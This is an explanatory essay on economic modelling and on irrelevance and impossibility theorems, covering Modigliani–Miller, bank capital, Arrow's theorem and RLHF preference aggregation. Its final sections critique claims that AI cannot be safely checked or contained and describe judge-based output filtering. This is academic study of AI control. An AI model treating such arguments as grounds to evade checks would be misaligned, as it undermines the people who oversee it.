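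Pfleiderer answered with the example of a rule that predicts American inflation from the average height of the previous year's male Oscar winners. He argued that nobody would believe it however well it predicted, and that if we search through enough rules, some absurd ones are almost certain to predict well. Suppose a million absurd rules each have an even chance of being right each year about whether inflation will rise or fall. After ten years, about 1,000 of them will have been right every time, a better record than that of a sensible forecaster who made one mistake. After another ten years, about one will be left. New data therefore help, as Friedman expected, but ten years is a long wait, and if we had started with a billion rules, about 1,000 would still be left after twenty years.

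Pfleiderer compared his filter to a prior probability, which is how likely we think a theory is to be true before seeing new data. Suppose we give the Oscar rule odds of one in a billion. Ten correct calls in a row are about 1,000 times more likely if the rule works than if its calls are right only by chance, so they raise the odds to about one in a million. In one place Pfleiderer put the prior at exactly zero, which goes too far, because then no amount of evidence could change our minds.

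Physicists accept quantum mechanics even though its assumptions defy common sense, which seems to make it a counterexample to the filter. Pfleiderer replied that its predictions match experiments to many decimal places and it contradicts nothing else we know about electrons. Economists usually have less data, and it is noisier. They also know a good deal about people from other sources, and can ask them what they are doing.

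He accepted the "as if" argument for billiards but doubted that it works for a company's finance chief. A player who takes 100 shots an hour for 10,000 hours takes a million shots and sees the result of each within seconds. A finance chief makes a few big decisions about borrowing in a year and may never find out whether they were right. Yet some economists model these decisions as if finance chiefs solved equations that take a researcher weeks or months of programming. Economists also have to guess what a finance chief is trying to achieve, while the rules of billiards are known to everyone.

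Averaging over many finance chiefs does not make the argument valid. The average of 100 guesses at the number of sweets in a jar is usually close, because each person can make a rough estimate and the errors tend to cancel, but the average of a million guesses at some very distant digit of π is worthless, because none of the guessers has any idea. An "as if" argument therefore needs some reason to think that behaviour gets close to the solution, such as long practice with quick feedback.

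Even someone who cares only about predictions has to check some assumptions. Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguished between generative assumptions, from which economists derive a hypothesis, and auxiliary assumptions, which describe the conditions of the test. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, every test result is weaker evidence for or against the hypothesis.

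### What an unrealistic model can support

Sugden had no patience with colleagues who admit in private that they are only playing a game with other theorists. He defended unrealistic models as a serious way to learn about the world, and his main examples were Akerlof's model and Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Anyone can run Schelling's model by placing dimes and pennies, which stand for two groups of people, on a board of 64 squares and leaving some squares empty. A person is content if, say, at least a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. Anyone who is not content moves to the nearest empty square where they would be. Sugden ran the model on a computer and confirmed that the two groups tend strongly to form separate clusters, even when the share of similar neighbours that people require is small.

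In Schelling's chequerboard model, mild preferences about neighbours produce sharp segregation. Although the model is unrealistic, this counterexample is enough to refute the argument that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice or deliberate policy. To conclude that mild preferences cause segregation in actual cities, we also need evidence that people have such preferences, and an inductive step from the board to the city. Trying boards of other shapes tests whether the result is robust, but only compares one model with another. For the inductive step, Sugden relied on the model's credibility, which he compared to that of a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as such people would.

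Credibility is a risky guide, since a well-told story can be convincing and wrong. Sugden also noticed that neither Akerlof nor Schelling committed himself to any specific inference from his model to the real world. They left readers to make that inference by intuition, which makes it easy for a chameleon model to be taken as a description of the world.

In *Economic Models as Analogies* (2013), Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues treat a model as an invented case to compare with real ones. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In a model where both care only about money, the first offers the minimum and the second accepts. Real people in experiments behave differently. These results would refute a general rule about how people bargain, but Gilboa and colleagues keep both the model and the experiment as cases. An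 economist predicting a real negotiation then has to judge which of the two it resembles more.

A model used in this way can suggest an explanation worth checking. One of their examples starts from Michael Spence's model, in which able workers get more education to show employers that they are able. A student who knows the model may see why a lawyer new to town would sign a five-year lease when a six-month one costs the same per month. Only a lawyer who expects to do well can afford the commitment, so the lease is a signal to clients. The student would still have to check whether this lawyer signed it for that reason.

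Gilboa and colleagues say that models, seen as cases, cannot be wrong if the mathematics is correct. That is true only because a case includes no general claim, so anyone who says that a real situation resembles the model must defend the resemblance. They were describing how economists work, without arguing that it is the best way. They noticed that economists have an awkward incentive, because they gain when a model seems to apply to more situations and risk nothing, since no failure can refute it. Pfleiderer thought well of their account but added that the strength of an analogy depends on how well the model passes the filter.

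The economist Dani Rodrik defends unrealistic models in his book *Economics Rules* (2015). He argues that economists need many models because none fits every setting, and that the skill lies in choosing the right one. In an interview with Prospect, *Dani Rodrik when economics works and when it doesn't*, he complained that economists sometimes become so fond of a model's mathematics that they study the mathematics instead of the economy.

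The predicted effect of a minimum wage can depend on the choice of model. Suppose a town has one employer, each worker produces $20 an hour, and it takes a wage of $10 to attract ten workers and $11 to attract eleven. Hiring the eleventh would mean paying all eleven $11, which would raise the hourly wage bill from $100 to $121. The extra $21 is more than the $20 the worker would produce, so the employer stops at ten. With a minimum wage of $11, the employer has to pay everyone $11 anyway, so the eleventh worker adds only $11 to the bill and the employer hires them. Where many employers compete for the same workers, the wage is already close to the $20 an hour that each worker produces. A minimum of $11 would have no effect there, and with a minimum above $20 some people would lose their jobs.

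An economist can investigate which model fits by finding out whether workers in the town could work for other employers. Without that evidence, supporters of a higher minimum wage can pick the first model and opponents the second. This is cherry-picking again, but of models rather than assumptions, and it gets easier as the number of models grows.

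## What do irrelevance theorems show about finance and policy?

An irrelevance theorem is a proof that some choice, such as how a company raises money, has no effect under stated conditions. Economists studying a choice often start with a model in which it makes no difference. The conditions are never exactly true, and people misuse the theorems in two opposite ways: some treat the conclusion as a fact about real companies or governments, and others reject the theorem and return to the faulty reasoning it corrects.

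The most famous irrelevance theorem is from *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Modigliani and Miller, 1958). A company can raise money by borrowing at interest (debt) or by selling shares (equity), whose owners get the profit left after interest. Modigliani and Miller proved that in a perfect market, the total value of a company's debt and shares is the same whatever the mix. Gifford (1998) reports that Miller, testifying in a bank's lawsuit, explained this with a joke in which the baseball player Yogi Berra is offered a pizza cut into quarters and asks for eight pieces instead because he is hungry.

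### Why borrowing doesn't make a company more valuable

Suppose two companies each own identical assets worth 100, which earn 4 in a bad year and 16 in a good one. Good and bad years are equally likely, so the assets earn 10 on average. One company has no debt. The other has borrowed 50 at 5 per cent, so it pays 2.5 in interest every year, and its shares are worth the remaining 50.

| | Return on shares, no debt | Return on shares, half debt |
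|---|---|---|
| Bad year | 4% | 3% |
| Good year | 16% | 27% |
| Average | 10% | 15% |

Borrowing has raised the shareholders' average return from 10 to 15 per cent, but it has also doubled the gap between a good year and a bad one, from 12 points to 24. The reward for taking risk, which is the shareholders' average return above what a safe lender earns, has doubled too, from 5 points to 10. In Modigliani and Miller's formula, the return on shares is a + (a − r) × D/S, where a is the return on the assets, r is the interest rate, and D and S are the values of the debt and the shares. Here that is 10 + 5 × 1 = 15. The indebted company still pays 10 per cent for its money overall, since half costs 5 per cent and half costs 15.

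This calculation assumed that the indebted company's shares are worth 50. Modigliani and Miller used arbitrage, which means swapping one investment for a better one at no extra cost, to prove that they must be worth 50. Suppose the shares sold for 60, making the whole company worth 110. Someone who owns a tenth of them receives 0.15 in a bad year and 1.35 in a good one. They could sell those shares for 6, borrow 5 at 5 per cent, and buy 11 per cent of the debt-free company. After interest, they would receive more in both cases, 0.19 in a bad year and 1.51 in a good one. Shareholders would therefore sell the indebted company's shares until the advantage disappeared.

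Now suppose the shares sold for only 40. Someone who owns a tenth of the debt-free company, worth 10, receives 0.4 or 1.6. A tenth of the indebted company's shares and a tenth of its debt would together pay the same amounts but cost only 4 + 5 = 9. Investors would buy the cheap shares until their price rose to 50. Neither half of the proof depends on how investors feel about risk, because everyone prefers more money in every kind of year.

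The proof also requires that investors can trade freely and borrow on the same terms as companies, that taxes do not favour debt, that bankruptcy destroys nothing of value, and that the mix of funding does not change what the assets earn. Modigliani and Miller discussed several exceptions themselves. They thought unequal borrowing rates would matter less than one might expect, because many investors could sell bonds they already owned instead of borrowing. Taxes were a more serious exception. If companies pay 30 per cent tax on profits after interest, the debt-free company in the example pays an average of 3 a year and the indebted one pays 2.25. The difference of 0.75 goes to the indebted company's investors instead of the government.

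According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the theorem's lesson is that companies should look for good investments first and worry about financing later. That may be sensible advice for a company with little debt and steady profits, but it is poor advice for one that could go bankrupt, and a finance chief can't use the theorem to determine which kind they work for.

### The claim that equity is expensive

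The opposite mistake is common in arguments about banks. Regulators require banks to fund some of their assets with equity, which bankers call capital. Banks can lend this money, but Admati and Hellwig (2019), in *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues*, complain that lobbyists and journalists often describe it as cash that banks must set aside. A bank with 97 in deposits and 3 in equity is insolvent if it loses 4, even if it keeps 15 in cash. If it had 85 in deposits and 15 in equity, it would still have 11 in equity after the same loss.

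Opponents of stricter rules also say that equity is expensive because shareholders expect higher returns than lenders. In the example above, shareholders in the half-debt company expect 15 per cent and lenders 5, so the average cost of money is 10 per cent. Replacing half of the debt with equity leaves that average unchanged, because the shares become safer and shareholders accept a lower return. With only 25 of debt, the gap between returns on shares in good and bad years falls from 24 points to 16, and the average return on shares falls to about 11.7 per cent. The average cost of money would rise to 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5 per cent only if shareholders went on demanding 15 per cent for the safer shares.

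Bank shareholders do have reasons to dislike equity. Debt has a tax advantage, and new equity protects the people who have already lent to the bank. Suppose a bank owes 95 and its assets will be worth either 85 or 115, with equal chances. Its lenders get 85 or 95, an average of 90, and its shareholders get nothing or 20, an average of 10. If the shareholders put in another 10 and the bank keeps it safe, the lenders get 95 for certain, and the shareholders get nothing or 30, an average of 15. The shareholders have paid 10 to make their stake worth 5 more. The other 5 has gone to the lenders, or to taxpayers if the government would have covered the lenders' losses.

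These are costs to shareholders but not to society, because someone else gains what the shareholders lose. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, often with Peter DeMarzo and Paul Pfleiderer, base much of their case for higher equity requirements on this distinction. They agree that the Modigliani–Miller conditions don't hold for real banks, but they keep the theorem's point that dividing up a risk differently does not by itself make it cheaper to bear. Anyone who says equity is costly has to name some other reason, and we can then ask who bears that cost.

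### Is high leverage optimal for banks?

*Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks* (DeAngelo and Stulz, 2013) argues that banks do best with high leverage, which means funding their assets largely with debt. Depositors accept low interest because they can withdraw or spend their money at any time, and companies that issue only shares can't offer that service. DeAngelo and Stulz kept most of the Modigliani–Miller model but added households and firms that can't easily use financial markets and will pay extra for safe, ready money.

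Suppose that safe assets earn 5 per cent and depositors accept 4 per cent. A bank with 50 in deposits gains 0.5 a year from the difference, and a bank with 90 gains 0.9. In the model, nothing offsets this gain, because a bank can trade away all the risk in its loans and so can never fail. Its best policy is therefore to borrow as much as possible. The model is unrealistic, but it includes no tax advantages or government guarantees, so it can soundly be used to refute the argument that banks must be borrowing heavily because of such distortions.

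But the title sounds like a claim about actual banks, and Pfleiderer used the paper as an example of a chameleon model. Governments limit bank borrowing mainly because banks fail, so we can't set the limit using a model in which banks can't fail. DeAngelo and Stulz acknowledged this, describing their model as "silent about whether such regulation is warranted". Their later version, *Liquid-claim production, risk management and bank capital structure*, moved the claim about high leverage into the subtitle and added that the result was not a policy recommendation.

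Admati and Hellwig (2018), in *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation*, replied that deposits are useful as ready money only while the bank is solvent. If its assets are risky, more equity makes the deposits safer and therefore more useful. They also doubted that banks would choose a safe level of debt. A bank borrows from thousands or millions of people, and each new lender can ask for collateral or a higher interest rate to cover the extra risk. This makes the earlier lenders less safe, but they aren't part of the negotiation and can't easily stop it. With DeMarzo and Pfleiderer, Admati and Hellwig had proved that the shareholders of a company already deep in debt never gain from a one-time chance to reduce it, and always gain from adding more on equal or better terms than the old debt. This result is also about a model, but the model has the advantage of including possible default.

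They were a little unfair to write that DeAngelo and Stulz assumed there was no uncertainty. In that model, individual loans can be risky, and the bank removes the risk by hedging. The objection still holds, because real banks can't hedge everything.

DeAngelo and Stulz had a better argument about the cost of moving to much higher equity. Admati and Hellwig had written in a 2013 book that raising equity from 3 to 25 per cent of banks' assets would have "no cost to society whatsoever". They argued that banks could keep all their deposits by selling new shares and buying more assets with the money. DeAngelo and Stulz pointed out that the Modigliani–Miller theorem holds a company's assets fixed, so it can't show that such an expansion is free. If a bank's debt stays the same but falls from 90 to 70 per cent of its assets, those assets must grow by 29 per cent. For American banks in 2013, that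 would have meant buying about $4 trillion more assets, which might make the largest banks even harder to let fail.

The 29 per cent figure assumes that banks need to keep all their debt, including debt that depositors would never use as money. Deposits averaged 80 per cent of American commercial banks' assets between 1896 and 2012. If only deposits mattered, a bank with 80 in deposits and 100 in assets could reach 25 per cent equity by replacing its other debt with equity and growing by about 7 per cent. DeAngelo and Stulz would object that some of the other debt is nearly as useful as deposits. Even so, the expansion could be much smaller than 29 per cent, and the disagreement is now about which kinds of bank debt people value and how much.

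*Bank Capital Structure and Regulation* (2021) cites Anna Kovner and Peter Van Tassel's finding that tighter regulation after the 2008 financial crisis lowered both the risk of American banks' shares and the banks' cost of capital. This is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that equity is expensive. But the new rules also made banks disclose more, so we can't attribute the whole effect to equity. The evidence so far supports requiring banks to hold a good deal more than 3 per cent equity, but it doesn't show that requiring 25 per cent would cost nothing.

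### Can a central bank change anything by buying bonds?

Neil Wallace applied the same reasoning to central banks. His *A Modigliani-Miller Theorem for Open-Market Operations* (1979, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1981) presented a model in which it makes no difference what a central bank buys or sells. Serlin, in *The Intuition behind Wallace Neutrality*, called the result shocking, since even inflation stays the same.

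Suppose a central bank creates new money and buys a $1,000 bond from each of 100 identical households. If the bonds later lose a fifth of their value, the central bank loses $20,000, and the government makes up the loss by taxing each household $200. Each household is left with $800, as if it had kept its bond. If the bonds gain value instead, the government cuts taxes by the amount of the gain. The households have sold their bonds but still bear the risk as taxpayers, so they have no reason to pay more for the bonds that remain.

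The result became a practical matter after 2008, when the Federal Reserve, having cut short-term interest rates almost to zero, began buying long-term bonds on a huge scale. This policy, quantitative easing, was supposed to raise the bonds' prices and so lower their yields, the returns buyers earn by holding them. At a conference in 2012, the economist Michael Woodford argued that further purchases would do nothing by themselves, and that the Fed should concentrate on telling people what it planned to do with interest rates. His argument, as quoted in *Woodford and QE3* (Hamilton 2012), needs two assumptions. People must value assets only for the money the assets pay, and all investors must be able to buy as much as they like at the same price.

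Bernanke (2012), who was then chairman of the Fed, gave reasons to doubt the second assumption. Regulations limit what some institutions can hold, small investors face high costs in some markets, and some risks are hard to hedge. He also reported estimates of what the purchases had done to the yield on ten-year government bonds:

| Purchases | Estimated fall in ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| First programme, $1.7 trillion | 0.40 to 1.10 percentage points |
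| Second programme, $600 billion | 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points |
| All purchases up to 2012 | 0.80 to 1.20 percentage points |

The highest estimates for the first two programmes are about three times the lowest, but none is zero. The estimates for both programmes are between 0.02 and 0.08 points per $100 billion of purchases.

Woodford could accept that yields fell and still defend the theorem. Many of the estimates come from event studies, which measure how yields move just after an announcement. An announcement of bond purchases may also persuade investors that the Fed will keep short-term rates low for longer. If they expect rates to be one percentage point lower for two of the next ten years, the ten-year yield should fall by about 0.2 points even if the purchases themselves have no effect. Wallace's result holds the rest of policy fixed, so such a fall doesn't contradict it. In the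 Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012), Masaaki Shirakawa, governor of the Bank of Japan, recalled that guidance about future rates had worked in Japan and that asset purchases had added rather little.

Hamilton shared some of Woodford's doubts about event studies but pointed to other evidence. Several groups of researchers, using different data and methods, had found that long-term yields were higher relative to short-term yields when the public held a larger share of long-term government debt. This evidence doesn't depend on announcements, although governments may choose to borrow long-term for reasons that also affect yields. Hamilton's own estimates of the effect were modest, and he thought the purchases mattered mainly as a way to make the Fed's promises believable.

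Hamilton also argued against the theorem's assumptions. The US Treasury issues ten-year bonds even though repeated three-month borrowing has been cheaper on average, which would make little sense if the length of its debt made no difference. Presumably the Treasury worries that short-term rates might jump and force it to raise taxes or cut spending at a bad time. In that case, the length of the debt does affect what people have to spend. Hamilton expected Woodford to answer that the taxes cause this effect, not the debt, but the debt still matters if changing it changes the taxes.

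Some people have gone further than Woodford and applied the theorem to monetary policy in general. In an exchange at Econlib, Arnold Kling described the Fed as just another bank, whose portfolio decisions "do not make a hole in the ocean". Scott Sumner disagreed, arguing that a permanent doubling of the money the Fed creates would eventually double prices. Woodford's first assumption, that people value assets only for the money they pay, is the weak one here, because people hold cash that pays no interest so that they can spend it.

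### Finding the condition that fails

An irrelevance theorem gives conditions under which a choice has no effect. It is most useful when the choice does have an effect, because at least one of the conditions must then be false. Miller (1988), in *The Modigliani-Miller Propositions After Thirty Years*, regretted not having stressed this side of the work more, and wrote that "showing what doesn't matter can also show, by implication, what does". Similarly, Arrow's theorem about voting shows that no procedure can meet every requirement on a list, so we have to look for a requirement to drop.

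This makes a vague dispute more specific. Economists with otherwise similar models disagreed about central bank purchases, and *Ricardian Equivalence and Money Dominated in Return* (1985) traces the disagreement to three assumptions: which measure of the government's deficit stays fixed, how much people differ from one another, and why they hold money. Economists can look for evidence on each assumption, which is much easier than settling whether purchases "matter" in general.

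The backwards reading has limits, because a false condition does not prove that the choice matters. The theorem may still hold under weaker conditions. Modigliani and Miller, for example, first assumed that all debt was safe, then showed that their main result still holds if riskier borrowers pay higher interest, as long as everyone faces the same schedule of rates. Critics who call a theorem's assumptions unrealistic therefore also need to show that the failure of a particular assumption changes the result, and measure by how much. A tax advantage worth a hundredth of a company's value and one worth a quarter both violate the theorem, but only the second should matter much to a finance chief.

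DeAngelo and Stulz objected to using Modigliani and Miller as the starting point for banks. They called it an "equity-biased baseline" because it gives no weight to the usefulness of deposits, and they proposed high leverage as the starting point instead. But their baseline is biased toward debt because it gives no weight to bank failures. Someone starting from either baseline has to add taxes and the cost of failures, and someone starting from Modigliani and Miller also has to add the value of deposits. If they measured everything correctly, they would reach the same answer. In practice nobody can measure all of it well, which is why each side would like the other to carry the burden of proof.

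## What do impossibility theorems show about voting and about AI?

An impossibility theorem, such as Arrow's, proves that nothing can meet every requirement on a stated list. People often remember the word "impossible" but forget the requirements, and they have done this with theorems about both voting and AI.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people are choosing between options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

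In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that other methods of combining people's rankings have failings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a social ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
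- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the social ranking always follows.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no voting method meets all five conditions. Majority voting breaks only the second. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, breaks the last. Suppose three of five voters rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two B supporters move A up to second place, A wins by 8 to 7, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before. One argument for the last condition is that it stops B's supporters from making B win by pretending to like A least.

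Some of Arrow's terms sound more dramatic than their definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia imagines a committee of three on which one member, Zelig, has no opinions and copies whoever is sitting nearest. Zelig is always in the majority, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, though he has no influence of his own. (The committee never sees every combination of rankings, so Arrow's first condition doesn't hold there.)

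### Is there a will of the people?

In 1982, the political scientist William Riker used Arrow's theorem to attack the idea that governments should carry out the will of the people. According to Ingham (2013), Riker thought talk of what the majority wants was often as meaningless as talk of the largest natural number.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie replied that majority cycles are rare in practice. He also accused Arrow's followers of using "irrelevant" in two senses. Under the independence condition, the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush in the 2000 American presidential election can't depend on voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right, since Lincoln wasn't running. But it also can't depend on their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was running. In his review, *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Keith Dowding found Mackie strong in his criticism of Riker's empirical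 claims but less convincing on the theory.

Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argued that even rare majority cycles count against Riker's opponents. These opponents hold, as a principle, that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider no other possible result better. A principle has to hold in possible elections as well as actual ones, so a single counterexample refutes it, however unlikely. A fair election with a majority cycle is such a counterexample, because the principle would make every result illegitimate, which is hard to believe.

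Ingham also separated the theorem from its applications. Objecting that the theorem assumes people could have any preferences makes no more sense than objecting that Pythagoras's theorem assumes a right angle. We can only ask whether the assumption suits a particular use. It suits Ingham's argument about legitimacy, but a town choosing a voting method has good reason to care how often cycles occur. Neither argument poses much of a problem for a more modest democrat, who wants governments to follow the majority's wishes only when these don't form a cycle.

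### Two ways out

One way to escape the theorem is to drop the first condition, because people's preferences are often more orderly than it allows for. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the three bears, who have to agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible, while Baby likes it warm, then hot, then cold. Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, majority voting always gives a ranking, and the winner is the favourite of the voter in the middle, which here is Baby's warm porridge. There is some evidence that discussion moves people's preferences towards this pattern.

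Amartya Sen explored another way out, which is to use more information than rankings contain. Suppose the three people in the original cycle score the options out of 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Third person | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 11 |

Their rankings still form a cycle, but B now wins easily. Arrow left such scores out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If the third person scored the options out of 100 instead, giving 20, 0 and 100, C would win. So anyone who uses scores to avoid the cycle has to explain why one person's points are worth as much as another's.

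### Voting on an AI system's answers

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better answer from each pair, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. When the people disagree, this process has to combine their preferences somehow.

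Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI democratically. But Arrow proved a different claim, that no voting method meets all five of his conditions. Many methods meet four of them, and the theorem leaves open whether one of these is best. Mishra's illustration also contains a slip. In it, three answers are the first choice of 30, 45 and 25 per cent of people. Mishra defines the plurality rule as choosing the answer with the most votes, which would be the second, but reports that it chooses the first.

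Mishra's stronger conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", relies on Sen's theorem about rights. Sen proved that no method can work for all preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and also let at least two people each decide a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. In Mishra's example, a chatbot can say that a political party is fascist (output 1), that it isn't (output 2), or that the matter is complicated (output 3). Person A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that personal rights require 3 to beat 1 and 2 to beat 3, and that this leads to a contradiction.

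The example doesn't produce a contradiction, because output 2 satisfies every requirement. It is B's favourite, so there is nothing both people prefer to it. We get a contradiction if B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3 instead. A's right then makes 3 beat 1, B's right makes 2 beat 3, and both people prefer 1 to 2. So Sen's theorem shows that rights and unanimity conflict for some combinations of preferences, whereas Mishra concludes that every RLHF system will be misaligned with every user in some way. Romer found the same confusion of "some" with "all" in Lucas. A chatbot can also give different users different answers, as Mishra's own proposal of separate models for separate groups would allow. If users care only about their own answers, the conflict disappears.

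Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, took a more constructive lesson from Arrow. They suggested relaxing the independence condition and choosing among the many methods that this allows. The choice matters, as their example of 23 voters shows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
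| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so a third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest one (A over B) and picks B. Developers therefore have to choose a method as well as whom to ask and what to ask them.

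AI developers may have chosen a voting rule without noticing. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, recall that if a reward model in standard RLHF can give each answer any score, the best possible one ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. Real reward models must compute scores from an answer's features, and they can then fail even to respect unanimity.

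A small version of their example has one voter and two features. The voter scores an answer by adding half the first feature to the second. Answer a has features 1 and 0, answer b has 0 and 0, and answer c has −0.1 and 0.1, so the voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and prefers c to b. Suppose the reward model can spread only a limited amount of weight over the two features. The largest score differences are between a and the other answers, and they depend mostly on the first feature, so training puts nearly all the weight there. The model then scores c at about −0.09 and b at 0, wrongly ranking b above c. With several voters, their disagreements can limit the weights in a similar way.

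Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible reward models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree, can still violate unanimity. They also proved that the simplest models respect unanimity if the training data contain comparisons of equal size spread evenly in all directions. Real data won't be this even, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully. Arrow's theorem doesn't make this failure unavoidable, because many methods respect unanimity.

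Other researchers have used Sen's approach to avoid the impossibility result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a way to maximise people's total welfare directly, partly because RLHF can give minorities too little weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between voting theory and AI training are not yet settled practice.

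### Can a program check whether an AI system is harmful?

Another family of impossibility arguments comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halts if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted.

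Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to argue that nobody can build a perfect safety checker for AI. Their proof has four steps:

1. Assume that a checker can tell, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T halts, does something harmful.
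3. The new program harms humans if and only if T halts.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is valid, but it is about a checker that has to work for every program. To apply it to a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human), Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. But a machine that can run any program won't necessarily run every program. A person with pencil, paper and enough patience can also carry out any program, which tells us very little about what that person will do.

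Their paper also defines "contain" unusually strictly, requiring a containment method to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Suppose a cautious checker looks at 1,000 programs, approves the 200 it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. Even if 790 of the blocked programs were harmless too, the checker let nothing harmful through. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, and most people would say it had contained the harmful programs.

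Alfonseca and colleagues were more careful in the body of their paper than in its title. They accepted that approximate methods might work with an arbitrarily small rate of error, and that engineers can already verify restricted kinds of program. They thought such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the hardest problems, such as epidemics and climate change. That may be true, but it is an engineering claim that they didn't prove. The Max Planck Society left out these qualifications in its press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, and said that controlling such an AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

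Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which takes the dangers of AI seriously, published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main objection is that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER added that complex systems may be very hard to predict in practice, which it considered a great potential source of risk.

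*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar theorem and describes systems that engineers could check. In one design, a program called a judge decides whether the AI system's output is acceptable, and if the judge rejects it, the user gets a safe default answer. This works for any system that is certain to halt, which developers can ensure by limiting the number of steps.

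The design is only as good as its judge, and Melo and colleagues admitted that defining one is the main difficulty. They also noted that a judge of single answers may not be enough for an agent, which acts in a loop. Checking a system in advance is possible in principle if it always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, but it may take far too long. An input of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The time required is a much better reason for worry than undecidability, because it applies to systems that people could build.

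*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still makes the stronger claim that absolute control of AI is impossible. It cites Melo and colleagues, although they mainly recommended building systems with guarantees. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms or that the speaker can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy claims that controlling AI is impossible in the first sense. But the theorems prove only that perfect checking of all programs is impossible. Those who say a particular well-designed system can't be controlled are still mostly relying on the second sense.

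### From singular points to disasters

A more extreme example is Jasper Yao's preprint *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), which claimed to prove that every useful neural network is full of "catastrophic failures" that no training can remove. A universal approximator is a family of functions, such as neural networks of unlimited size, that can come as close as we like to any continuous function.

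Yao's argument relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney about singularities, which are points where a smooth map stops being locally reversible. Whitney proved that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has singular points only along certain curves, called folds, and at isolated points on those curves, called cusps. If we fold a sheet of paper and press it flat, only the points on the crease are singular. Yao drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the theorem, that almost every smooth function has a dense set of catastrophic points, meaning that every region, however small, contains one. Yao also wrote that these functions have "measure 1", which presupposes a way of picking functions at random, but never said what it was.

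Singular points aren't dangerous either. The function x² has one at 0, where moving x by 0.01 changes the output by only 0.0001, whereas Yao was worried about outputs that change too much. For ReLU networks, which are built from the function max(0, x), Yao counted the kinks as catastrophes. But at the kink in max(0, x), the slope changes from 0 to 1 and the output doesn't jump. Later in the preprint "catastrophe" means a sudden change in a network's behaviour, and by the end it means that the network is unsafe and unaligned. A network can switch suddenly from "cat" to "dog" without hurting anyone, and one that gave everybody the same dangerous advice would have no sudden changes.

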